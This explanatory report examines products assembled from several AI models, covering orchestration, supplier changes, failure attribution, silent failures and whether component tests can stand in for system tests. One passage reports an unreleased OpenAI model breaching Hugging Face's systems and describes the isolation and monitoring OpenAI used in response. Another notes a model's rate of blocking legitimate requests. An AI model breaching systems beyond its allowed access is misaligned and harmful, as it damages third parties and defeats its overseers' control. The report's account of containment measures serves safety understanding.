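| 3. Draw a boat in a lock | Task 1 | A description based on the notes | Nano Banana |
| 4. Show the boat rising | Task 3 | The picture and a description of the motion | Veo 3.1 |

Tasks 2 and 3 need only the research, so they can run at the same time. If the research takes four minutes, the text two, the picture one and the video three, the work takes 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 minutes instead of 10, because the text is ready before the video.

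The orchestrator then chooses the models based on Perplexity's view of what each does well. HuggingGPT ranks models by downloads, which is crude because a popular model may be wrong for a particular request. At the launch, an executive called Opus 4.6 "a terrible writer", and VentureBeat reports that Gemini tends to write better, so the text goes to Gemini here. Users can also assign subtasks to particular models.

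Each model receives only what the orchestrator sends it. For example, the gates of a canal lock meet in a V that points towards the higher water, so that the water pressure holds them shut. If Claude, as the orchestrator, leaves this out of the description it sends to Nano Banana, Nano Banana may draw the gates backwards, and Veo will then animate the incorrect image.

Checking the results is the hardest part of a multimodal request, and HuggingGPT had no separate stage for it. Claude can compare the picture with the research notes, but even Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, takes in only text and images, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A Claude orchestrator would have to judge the video from still frames, which could show whether the water rises, and it couldn't check the soundtrack. It could have Gemini check the video, but Gemini and the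 video model are both Google's and may miss the same errors.

Techzine reports that when Computer runs into a problem, it creates more sub-agents (model-driven assistants with one job each) to solve it. This helps with problems the system detects, such as a failed download that produces an error message, but not with a backwards gate, which produces none.

Finally, the orchestrator combines the pieces, and it may then act on the result. Perplexity advertises that a single prompt can produce research, analysis, a finished document, an email and a scheduled follow-up, with no action by the user in between. The probabilities multiply as they do for a cascade, so if each of these five steps is right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right about 77% of the time. A mistake in the research would also reach the email's recipients before the user had read the document.

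### Are the models specialising?

Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, told Goldman (2026), in *After months of quiet, Perplexity's CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*: "The orchestration is the product. The model is a tool." The argument is that models are getting better at different things, so a company that can assign each job to the best model will outdo any single lab. The Decoder's *Perplexity Computer bundles rival AI models into one agentic workflow system* calls this argument convenient for a company built on other companies' models, but says it may still be right.

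Perplexity's main evidence that different models are best at different jobs is its customers' behaviour. In January 2025, two models handled more than 90% of the tasks that businesses ran on its platform. By December, no model handled more than 25%. But usage could also spread out because there were more good models to choose from, even if they were interchangeable. Executives said that part of the shift came from Perplexity's own software, which routes tasks to models, so the figures partly reflect the company's decisions. A comparison of several models on the same tasks would be better evidence if it showed that different models did best at different jobs, and by how much.

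Some results from November 2026 point that way. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on a widely used overall index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks that span several apps, according to Anthropic's own table. Those tasks are close to the kind of work Computer does, though the gap is small.

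The difference in price is much larger. Meta's Muse Ember, a model for repetitive tasks, costs $0.10 per million input tokens (pieces of text), compared with $8 for Fable 5.2. An integrator can save a lot of money by using an expensive model for planning and a cheap one for routine work, regardless of which companies make the models.

The opposing argument is that the leading labs will build the same abilities into their own products. In July 2026 OpenAI added ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, to its app. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) describes it as using connected apps and files to do research and create documents, which Perplexity's product also does. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just launched its most powerful Claude ahead of its IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 can itself act as an orchestrator and give simpler tasks to smaller models. Anthropic has its own cheaper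 models for those tasks.

Fable 5.2 outputs only text, so a system built on it still needs another developer's models to make pictures or video. Google, by contrast, already makes every model in the canal-lock table and would only have to add the planner. Perplexity's coordination adds the least where one lab has a good model for every modality.

The change of orchestrator in May also weakens the case for specialisation. GPT-5.5 took over planning from Claude within ten weeks of the launch, which suggests that planning was not Claude's speciality. The change supports a more modest claim, that the lead passes quickly from lab to lab and a company tied to none of them can switch to whichever model is ahead. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new top models within ten days.

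Customers are paying for the combination. Asplund's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* gives an estimate of $500 million for Perplexity's annualised revenue in April 2026, more than four times the figure a year earlier. That estimate covers the whole company and doesn't measure how well the system works. Karo reports that Computer can also pass tasks to OpenAI's ChatGPT Dots and receive tasks from it, so an integrator's whole product can become a component in a supplier's.

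### What is known about the whole product

Perplexity told reporters at the launch that it had run thousands of tasks on Computer internally, from publishing web copy to building apps. VentureBeat's report includes no success rate. In September the company introduced Hybrid Compute, which splits a task between models in the cloud and a model on the user's own machine. Bonifacic reports that the company answered a question about benchmarking the mixed system without giving any figures.

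Perplexity does test whole applications, but with imitated replies from outside services, including a language model's API. The Geek's *Perplexity доверила GPT-6 Astra работу с реальными системами*, a Russian news report, cites the company's co-founder Johnny Ho as saying that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produces these replies and writes small test programs around an application, so that developers can see how the parts interact. Such a test can reveal that the software mishandles a reply, but it can't show how often the real model would send a bad one, because the reply is imitated. Ho also said that Perplexity checks GPT-6 Astra's work noticeably less often than it checked earlier models' work.

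Karo's review is the most detailed outside account of Computer. Karo scores it 9 out of 10 for turning research into a finished document, 7 for automated and recurring work, and 5 for predictable costs. The review notes that automated runs need checking, and Karo concludes that Computer is worth paying for if the user reviews the work before sending it out. These are one customer's impressions over nine months in which the models changed, and they can't replace an end-to-end test with fixed tasks and a published pass rate.

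Any such test would soon be out of date. If four jobs can each go to one of three models, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and a result for one may not hold for the others. Since September, users have also been able to set the system's effort level.

*What is Computer?* promises an isolated cloud environment, which limits the damage a malfunctioning agent can do to the user's own computer but doesn't prevent false statements in a report or harmful pictures. The big labs publish safety documents for their own models, but a document about Claude doesn't cover Claude writing prompts for Veo. Perplexity's introduction includes no safety assessment of the assembled product and doesn't explain who is responsible for a wrong or harmful result. These omissions alone prove little, because companies usually deal with liability in their terms of use, and European and American law may impose duties on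 an integrator regardless of those terms.

### When a supplier changes or withdraws a model

DigitalOcean, a cloud company that offers other developers' models, publishes a list of the models it retires. It retired three Claude models on 19 February 2026 and a fourth, Claude 3 Opus, six days later. The list gives a newer Claude model as the replacement for each. Customers have to change the model's name in their software and should review their prompts, because the new model follows instructions more precisely.

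Replacing a model with one that follows instructions more precisely can break a chain of components. Suppose a developer told a model to summarise its research in one sentence, but it always wrote a paragraph, and the next component came to depend on that paragraph. If the replacement writes one sentence, as instructed, the next component has too little to work with, and no error message appears.

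Other changes cause failures that are easier to notice. Many orchestrators force a model to call a particular tool, which guarantees a structured message. According to TecAdmin, Fable 5.2 returns an error for such requests, and its step-by-step reasoning cannot be switched off. If an integrator changed only the model's name, the whole system could stop working.

A supplier's update can also change what a product refuses to do. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1 did. An integrator that switches to the new model gets this change whether or not it wanted its product to be more permissive.

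Some models are unavailable to most integrators. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, only to approved security customers. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5.2 mostly to organisations it has verified. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A product that assigns every job to the best model can therefore choose only from the models its suppliers will sell it.

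Integrators can make a model change less disruptive by controlling when it takes effect. Draftbit, a tool for building apps, made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol its defaults on the day they came out. Draftbit's *Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol have arrived!* explains that conversations already under way kept their old model. The timing matters more for Computer, whose tasks can last for months. A three-month task begun on the day Computer launched would have outlasted two orchestrators, so Perplexity would have had to keep the old models running for it or have a different model finish the work.

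Srinivas told Goldman that he wasn't worried about suppliers limiting Perplexity's access. He said that Anthropic and Google had sent congratulations on the launch, and that Perplexity would adapt if access changed. VentureBeat is less sure the goodwill will last, since the same suppliers sell rival agents. The Chinese models that Perplexity runs itself give it some protection, because a supplier can't take back weights that others have already downloaded. But all eight of the November models in TecAdmin's list, including Alibaba's, are available only through an API, so an integrator that loses access to one of them can't keep running it.

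## Finding which component caused a failure

An integrator that can switch suppliers, as Perplexity does, still has to know which model to replace when the product makes a mistake. The mistake appears in the final output but may have started anywhere in the chain.

### One wrong booking code

In the airline cascade described earlier, Nova-3 transcribes the caller, GPT-5.4 writes the replies and Sonic 3 speaks them. Suppose the caller reads out ZKLX8E and the agent reads back Z, K, L, X, A, E. Any of the three models could have turned the 8 into an A, and four stored records would show which one did.

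| Record | Recogniser at fault | Language model at fault | Synthesiser at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of the caller | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Transcript | A | 8 | 8 |
| Written reply | A | A | 8 |
| Recording of the agent | A | A | A |

The component at fault is the one whose output first contains A in place of 8. Without the transcript, the integrator can't distinguish a recogniser's error from a language model's, and with only a recording of the call, it can't rule out any of the three components. Bogavelli and colleagues make these comparisons separately in their tests of voice agents. A speech-to-speech model produces no transcript or written reply to compare, but its tool calls are text. If it looked up ZKLX8E and then said A, it recognised the code correctly and the error was in its speech.

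Sometimes the records show where an error occurred but not what to change. For example, GPT-5.4 might write a code as a single word, which Sonic 3 then tries to pronounce. The text is correct, but any synthesiser would have trouble reading it aloud. The simplest fix is to tell GPT-5.4 to spell codes out.

EVA-Bench reports a link between accurate transcription and completed tasks, but the link is an average over many calls, so an airline can't use it to find out what went wrong in a particular call.

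### The decisive error

Most research on this problem looks for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write it roughly as

i* = min { i : Z(τᵢ) = 0 },

where τᵢ is the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step i and let the system continue, and Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. If Nova-3 wrote the A, correcting either the transcript or GPT-5.4's reply would have produced the right code. The definition picks the transcript because it came first.

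Under this definition, no step counts as the cause when a run contains two independent errors. If Nova-3 garbles the code and Sonic 3 garbles the departure time, correcting only one of the errors still leaves a failed call.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition, the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose the airline's rules require GPT-5.4 to confirm every code before using it, and it doesn't. Nova-3 is still at fault under Liao's definition, since a correct transcript would have saved the call, but under Chen's the fault is GPT-5.4's because it was supposed to catch the mistake. When the two models come from different companies, the choice of definition also determines which company is at fault.

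Experts also disagree when they apply the same definition. When Chen and colleagues had people independently label 220 failures, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Asking a language model to find the error

Labelling failures by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. The standard test is Who&When, a benchmark from May 2025 with 184 logs of failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. Automatically assembled teams produced 126 of the logs, with an average of 9 steps each. Magentic-One, a hand-built system, produced the other 58, with an average of 29 steps each.

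The benchmark came with three methods. A model can read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it finds the error, or repeatedly choose the half of the log that contains the error. The table gives the percentage scores that Liao and colleagues list for these methods, followed by some of the best results since.

| Method | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step | Long logs, agent | Long logs, step |
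|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 59.5 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 5.2 |
| Step by step | 28.3 | 17.8 | 34.3 | 6.9 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |
| Liao and colleagues | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| Guo and colleagues | 66.7 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompt | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
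| Claude Opus 5, plain prompt | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

On short logs, all three original methods were slightly worse than random guessing at identifying the step that caused the failure. Identifying the agent is easier because a log has far fewer agents than steps. It is also closer to what an integrator needs to choose which component to replace. However, the agents in Who&When are language models in different roles, not recognisers or synthesisers.

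Liao and colleagues trace how information passed from step to step, select up to four suspects, and ask a model which correction would have made the run succeed. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines handoffs to distinguish a component that introduced an error from one that passed it on. In one log, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeated the mistake. Comparing what an agent received with what it wrote locates this error, while knowing only which agents used whose output does not.

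Much of the progress may come from better models. Liao and colleagues' elaborate method brought GPT-4o, a model from 2024, roughly level with newer models given a plain prompt. The plain-prompt results come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long logs, in which the top score of 39.3% would be 11 correct answers, so the order of the leading methods is uncertain. Stronger models have come out since, but an integrator who relied on any of these methods would look at the wrong step in more than half of long failures.

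Scores are much higher when researchers plant the errors. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and inserting one mistake. Guo and colleagues found the faulty step in 80.9% of Magentic-One runs with planted errors, compared with 31.0% of runs with natural errors in the same system. Run length explains part of the difference, since their score on planted errors fell to 56.1% when agents took more than seven steps.

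Planted errors may also stand out, and can often be recognised without following the chain. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall on a benchmark mixing planted and natural errors, doing better on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones.

### Estimating each component's share of failures

An integrator may want to know which component causes the most trouble overall, more than which one caused trouble in a single call. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) estimates this without needing the right answer for any input. The main test system inspects railway lines. A detector finds objects in a camera image and passes some of them to classifiers, one of which reads speed signs.

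One method is to run the system on an ordinary picture and record what each component receives and produces, then change the picture in a way that should not affect the answer, such as by adding artificial fog, and run it again. Each component has a list of expectations for the second run. The detector should report no new objects, and the objects it still finds should keep their labels and nearly the same positions. A classifier should give the same label as before.

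Let Sᵢ be 1 if component i meets all its expectations and 0 if it breaks any. For m components, the score for the whole system is

S = S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₘ,

so a test counts as a system failure if any component deviates. Each component's failure contribution is

FCᵢ = (failed tests in which component i deviated) / (all failed tests),

and its share of the blame is

αᵢ = FCᵢ / (FC₁ + FC₂ + … + FCₘ).

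If the detector deviates in 150 of 200 failed tests and the sign reader in 100, their contributions are 0.75 and 0.50, and their shares are 60% and 40%. The method needs only each component's inputs and outputs, so an integrator can apply it to models whose weights it doesn't have.

The shares of blame can mislead because later components can pass on an earlier component's error. Suppose background noise makes Nova-3 write the wrong code in 100 calls, while the other two models work perfectly. GPT-5.4 repeats the wrong code and Sonic 3 reads it aloud, so all three outputs differ from those produced without the noise. Each component gets a third of the blame, although Nova-3 caused every failure. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation, not causation.

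The choice of expectations can also shift blame. In the railway test, the detector's rules forbid only new objects, so a detector that misses a speed sign in the fog breaks none of them. The sign reader then never runs on the foggy picture. The published procedure adds a mark against any component that runs on only one version of the picture, so if the test counts as a failure at all, the sign reader is blamed even though the detector never passed it the sign.

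The published results are a weak test of the method. By the formula, the shares should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.85 for fog (0.45, 0.30 and 0.10) and 1.05 for brightness. In a separate check on three image classifiers, the method estimated each one's accuracy to within 2 percentage points. It misidentified the least accurate one, though the bottom two were only 0.16 points apart. These classifiers run in parallel, so the check couldn't show whether the method can trace an error through a chain of components.

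A version for software that reads text in pictures accepts any output within two characters of the original, so it would accept ZKLXAE for ZKLX8E.

### Rerunning the system with one thing changed

To tell a cause from its symptoms, an integrator can correct one component's output and rerun everything after it. In the airline example, the integrator would replace the A in the transcript with an 8 and let GPT-5.4 and Sonic 3 continue. One success would prove little, because the same cascade passed about half its calls on accuracy in EVA-Bench, so the rerun might have succeeded by luck. The integrator also has to rerun the call with the wrong transcript, and to repeat both versions several times. If 18 of 20 corrected runs succeed and only 3 of 20 uncorrected ones do, the transcript was almost certainly the problem.

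*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that any claim about why an agent failed should rest on reruns of this kind, or on a method validated against them. A reader of a finished log can't tell a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. Liao and colleagues' method doesn't meet this standard, because it relies only on a model's judgment of what a correction would have changed.

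A system restored to an earlier point can behave differently from the original run if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment, with no AI model involved, at 24 points and continued from restored copies. In a version of the experiment where all copies started from the same random seed, the copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when simulated tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. When they saved that as well, the copies matched the original run at all 24 points.

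Reruns have helped modestly so far. Chen and colleagues let a model test its guesses by rerunning the system, which raised its accuracy at identifying the step responsible from 30.3% to 33.3%. *ReplayRCA* (2026) gives credit for any correction that works on replay, even if it doesn't target the earliest cause. Such a correction may be all an integrator needs to repair the product, but it doesn't settle a dispute between suppliers.

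### Failures that nobody notices

All of these methods start from a known failure. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected reports of 150 incidents in systems with several AI components and classified 51% as silent, meaning the system kept producing wrong output that passed every automatic check. Silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

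In one incident, a company's scheduled job rebuilt a document search index with a new encoder, while the software that encoded users' questions kept the old one. Each component worked as designed, but the two encoders' vectors weren't comparable. The search kept returning documents, most of them presumably irrelevant, and a language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained.

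These figures have limitations. Of the 150 reports, 97 came from 12 open-source projects, mostly tools for building text systems, and 53 came from a small number of companies. Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented cause that had affected users or triggered an alarm. This excludes silent failures that nobody noticed, so the true share could be higher than 51%. The detection times are averages, which a few very long incidents can raise.

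At least one incident looks technically doubtful. Paul and Nandy describe a threshold of 0.85 that became 0.85000000000000001 as it passed from a Python program to a TypeScript one and back. A test for exact equality then failed, and 23% of results disappeared. But both languages normally store numbers in the same 64-bit format, in which neighbouring values near 0.85 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart. These two numbers differ by only 10⁻¹⁷, so a computer using this format stores them as the same value and the test succeeds. The explanation given therefore doesn't work, though the software may have used another format or compared the numbers as text.

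Paul and Nandy also tried remedies on a single test system with six components. They planted the 23 kinds of failure they had found in the reports, and checks on the quality of what passes between components caught 73% of the silent ones. They warn that the results may not carry over to other systems.

### When the parts belong to different companies

In a cascade, all data passed between suppliers' components goes through the integrator's software. An integrator that logs this data can locate many errors without a supplier's help, which it can't do inside a speech-to-speech model. But the logs need to include each component's full input as well as its output. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the system description from their logs, accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure fell from 30% to 17%, and accuracy at identifying the component fell from 66% to 54%. They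 judge that at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When dataset, which contains only outputs, can't be reliably attributed from outputs alone.

The integrator can't see some components' inputs. GPT Image 2, for example, rewrites prompts internally, so the integrator's log contains the prompt it sent but not the one the image generator received. If the picture is wrong, the integrator can't tell whether the error came from the rewriting or the image generation. Suppliers have even less information. Cartesia receives text and returns speech, so if the agent says A, Cartesia can check whether the text contained an A but not what the caller said.

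Hidden model versions make it harder to trace failures discovered late. If a supplier updates a model under the same name before anyone notices a silent failure, a rerun tests a different system. If the rerun succeeds, the supplier might have fixed the fault, or the original failure might have happened by chance.

An integrator can rerun a model hosted on a supplier's computers only while the supplier still offers it. Even then, Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be impossible, as it was on the one service they tried. Without exact replay, the integrator has to run the corrected and uncorrected versions many times and compare their success rates, paying for every call. If it can download the model's weights, it can at least keep the exact version.

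A supplier that disputes the blame usually can't investigate the failure as fully as the integrator can. An API contract for speech synthesis, for example, doesn't normally entitle Cartesia to see an airline customer's prompts or to rerun OpenAI's model with them. The integrator holds most of the evidence and decides which tests to run, even though its own prompts or software may have caused the failure.

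## Whether tests of the parts can stand in for a test of the whole

An integrator would rather find a fault before its customers do. Suppose it can choose among 5 speech recognisers, 10 language models, 6 image generators and 5 speech synthesisers. These make

5 × 10 × 6 × 5 = 1,500

possible systems, and an update to a single language model changes 5 × 6 × 5 = 150 of them. At the 1,065 calls that EVA-Bench spent on each voice agent, testing all 1,500 once would take about 1.6 million calls. Component tests are far cheaper, because there are only 26 components and an update to one of them requires only one new test. Whether those 26 results tell the integrator enough depends on what it wants to know, and the answer is different for safety and for performance.

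### Two views of where safety lies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that most safety questions make no sense until someone specifies how and where a model will be used. For example, they point out that a phishing email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with a link to a harmful web page. That page isn't given to the model, so the only way to make the model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners.

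Assembling a product from several models makes misuse harder to detect by testing each model separately, because each may receive only a fragment of the request. If a user asks an orchestrated system for a fake letter from a bank and a matching voice message, the image generator gets a request for a letterhead and the synthesiser gets a few sentences to read aloud. No test of the synthesiser alone could show that its output would be used in a fraud. The orchestrator receives the whole request, so a check there is more likely to detect the fraud.

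The essay is mainly about misuse, and it allows exceptions such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make because they are harmful whatever the user does with them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think testing models gives useful early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements on either side and argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it.

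The main reason to test models individually is to find dangerous abilities. If a language model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, every product that contains it may have that ability too, and the model's developer is in the best position to find out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, which may mean making a separate one. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, it may also retrain the model to bring out harmful skills, as an attacker could. An integrator with ordinary API access can do neither, and could easily mistake a refusal for an inability.

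A model can also do harm before anyone builds a product on it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Much of OpenAI's response concerned the system around the model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes cutting training computers off from the internet and monitoring all internal uses that involve tools. The model was able to breach other people's computers, but whether it could reach them depended on safeguards like these.

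*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of assessment. Upstream assessment examines what a model might do in any application, such as explain how to make a bomb. Downstream assessment, the tradition in safety engineering, examines a system where it will operate, such as a self-driving car on particular roads and in particular weather. An integrator needs both, but it can't do most of the upstream tests itself. Its suppliers can't do the downstream tests without knowing its product.

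### What the labs' frameworks cover

The leading labs already test more than bare models. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for testing with the best available scaffolds, the software and tools that surround a model and help it work. It covers new models, new agents, and significant changes in how an existing model is deployed. It treats any single result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities. By that reasoning, a component test can show that an ability exists without establishing a limit on what a later system will do with the model.

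OpenAI was rewriting that document in August 2026, but the lower-bound rule also appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026. For models under the European Union's AI Act, the framework commits the company to updating its safety report when there is good reason to think that the risk is no longer acceptable. Its examples include a serious incident and an integration into OpenAI's own systems that materially raises the risk, but not a customer's combination of an OpenAI model with another company's. For influence campaigns and other forms of manipulation, the framework suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

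Safety scores also depend on which safeguards were active during the test. OpenAI tested a preview of GPT-5.6 for disallowed output without system-level safeguards, to check the model's underlying behaviour. The results help an integrator judge what might get through if the outer filters fail, but they don't measure the safety of the integrator's product, which has its own prompts and filters.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its danger thresholds in terms of "AI systems" and requires reports that consider a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards together. It also notes that the overall risk depends on many developers, but the concern there is that a careful developer might pause while rivals with weaker protections move ahead. That is a different problem from the possibility that two developers' models might together do something neither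 could do alone.

### Choosing a model for each part

Component tests have been a better guide to performance. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, looked for the best language model for each part of a fixed system. They used ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and three kinds of system. In the first, one part drafts an answer, another criticises it and a third revises it. In the second, three parts propose answers and three more debate them. In the third, one part finds a task in a table and another solves it. Chen and colleagues chose the models using half of each dataset and scored the results on the other half.

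| System | Task | Best single model throughout | Chosen mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, criticise, revise | Predicting a program's output | 89% | 95% |
| Draft, criticise, revise | Writing a paragraph with 20 to 30 given concepts | 75% | 84% |
| Debate | Short factual questions | 21% | 28% |
| Debate | Checking claims | 65% | 70% |
| Find, solve | First synthetic puzzle | 30% | 100% |
| Find, solve | Second synthetic puzzle | 44% | 100% |

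The paper's headline figure is a gain of 5% to 70%, but the gains of 70 and 56 points come from the two puzzles, which are artificial. On the four existing benchmarks the gains are 5 to 9 points. (The paper prints 11 for the paragraph-writing task, although its own scores differ by 9.)

The first puzzle shows how testing the parts can help. The system has to find a numbered task in a long table and solve it, for example "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?" The comparison is true and counts as 1, so the answer is 49. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right task but got the comparison wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the tasks it was given but often picked the wrong one from the table. With Claude finding the task and Gemini solving it, the system was always right.

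An integrator that looked only at final answers could miss this combination. Suppose it starts with GPT-4o mini in both parts. Switching only the first part to Claude doesn't improve the final answers, because the second part still gets the comparison wrong, and switching only the second part doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model judge each part separately, given its input, its output and the correct answer. This approach found the best combination after trying 10 of the 25 that five models allow. The reduction in trials grows with the number of parts. Ten models in a six-part debate make a million combinations, while trying each model once in each part takes 60 trials.

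The method works best if improving one part improves the whole. Chen and colleagues write the system's performance on a task as

p = h(p₁, p₂, …, p_L),

where pᵢ is the performance of part i, L is the number of parts and h never falls when one of the pᵢ rises. They add two conditions. The best model for one part must not depend on which models fill the others, and a better model in one part must not make another part worse. If both hold, and each task has a single best combination, their procedure is certain to find the best combination for the training data. They acknowledge that the conditions don't always hold in practice.

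Their own debating system seems to break the first condition. Its three proposers all do the same job, so if the best model for that job didn't depend on the others, the same model should fill all three places, barring ties. For the factual questions, the procedure chose three different models. On one question, GPT-4o in all three places gave the wrong answer, 8, every time, and the debaters never corrected it. The three different models proposed 8, 3 and −18, and the debaters correctly chose 3. Part of a proposer's value was that it made different mistakes from the others, and testing one proposer alone can't measure that.

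The study doesn't show that separate component tests can replace an end-to-end test. The judging model assessed each part at work inside the system, and the scores in the table come from end-to-end tests. In addition, all the parts were language models exchanging text. In a voice agent, a stronger language model may answer more accurately but keep the caller waiting, so "better" is ambiguous.

### Models that read every fact and still choose wrongly

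A system can also pass every test of its parts because the tests leave out the hardest part of the job. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed image-reading models a grid of cards, each listing an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatibility with other items. With eight cards, the model had to choose three that fitted the budgets, met the colour and type rules and were all compatible. Google's Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but only 19.75% of its choices from eight cards were valid. If only one of the 56 possible choices is valid, random guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

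Reading a full grid is harder than reading one card, so Dai and colleagues also showed four models the whole grid and asked about individual facts in it. They then counted only the grids on which a model answered all of these questions correctly. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-3B did so on 362 of 400 grids, but made a valid choice on just 5.8% of those. Giving the facts as text helped most models, but many errors remained. Gemma-3-27B's rate of valid choices rose only to 33.5%.

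The difficulty was applying the rules together. Another Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, made valid choices 95.25% of the time when only the colour and type rules applied, 49.5% with only the cost and weight limits, and 29.75% with only compatibility. Multiplying these rates gives 14%, close to the 13.25% it scored with all the rules at once. The match may be a coincidence, because a choice has more ways to be valid when fewer rules apply. Still, it suggests that testing each kind of rule separately might have predicted the failure, while testing reading could not have.

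This study tests composition inside a single model. No model passes its output to another company's model, so the study doesn't measure what is lost at the interface between them. The models tested are open ones with at most 32 billion parameters. A leading commercial model with time to reason could check all 56 combinations, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems*, created something closer to a cascade. In each test, a single model described a picture, drew a new one from its description, and answered questions about the new picture, with no memory carried over between steps. On pictures containing a lot of text, UniWorld-V1 and OmniGen2 scored 81% and 79% respectively with the originals, but 29% and 57% with their own redrawn pictures.

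A test of reading alone would have ranked UniWorld-V1 and OmniGen2 as equals. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced only the drawing step, UniWorld-V1's score on a subset of these questions rose by 39 points and OmniGen2's by 12, while replacing the describing step lowered both scores slightly. So much of the loss came from the drawing step, and a test of how well each model draws text might have revealed it. The end-to-end test showed that such a test was needed.

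### Telling inherited ability from added ability

An integrator whose finished system scores well may want to know how much of the score is due to the parts it started with. *DRVEXO-4B-Unified* (Li, 2026) describes an assistant meant for people who wear robotic exoskeletons. Its language and vision model, speech encoder and speech generator all come from Alibaba's Qwen family. The developer, Yujie Intelligence, trained three small scorers that rank possible actions and a connector between the speech encoder and the language model.

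The system scored 74.2% on MMMU, a set of 900 questions about images, compared with published scores of 66.6% for InternVL3.5-4B and 48.8% for Gemma 3 4B. Alibaba's published score for Qwen3.5-4B, the model inside the system, is 77.6%, so these comparisons don't show that the assembly added anything.

The two scores come from different test conditions, so the 3.4-point gap does not show that assembling the models hurt performance. An earlier run of the same assembled system had scored 58.3%. Li then changed the image handling, prompt format, sampling and permitted answer length, and the score rose by almost 16 points. A difference in any of these could produce a 3.4-point gap between two developers' tests.

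Li describes the comparison that would settle the matter but did not run it. It keeps the prompts, image processing, random seeds and scoring the same, and changes only whether the original model or the assembled one answers. Then

inherited ability = S(original), added ability = S(assembled) − S(original),

where S is the score under those shared conditions. On image questions the difference may well be close to zero, since Yujie Intelligence kept the language model frozen while training the connector and changed no weights during the final assembly. A similar test of the connector would keep the recordings and the language model fixed. The comparison of voice systems with matched language models, described earlier, used this kind of control.

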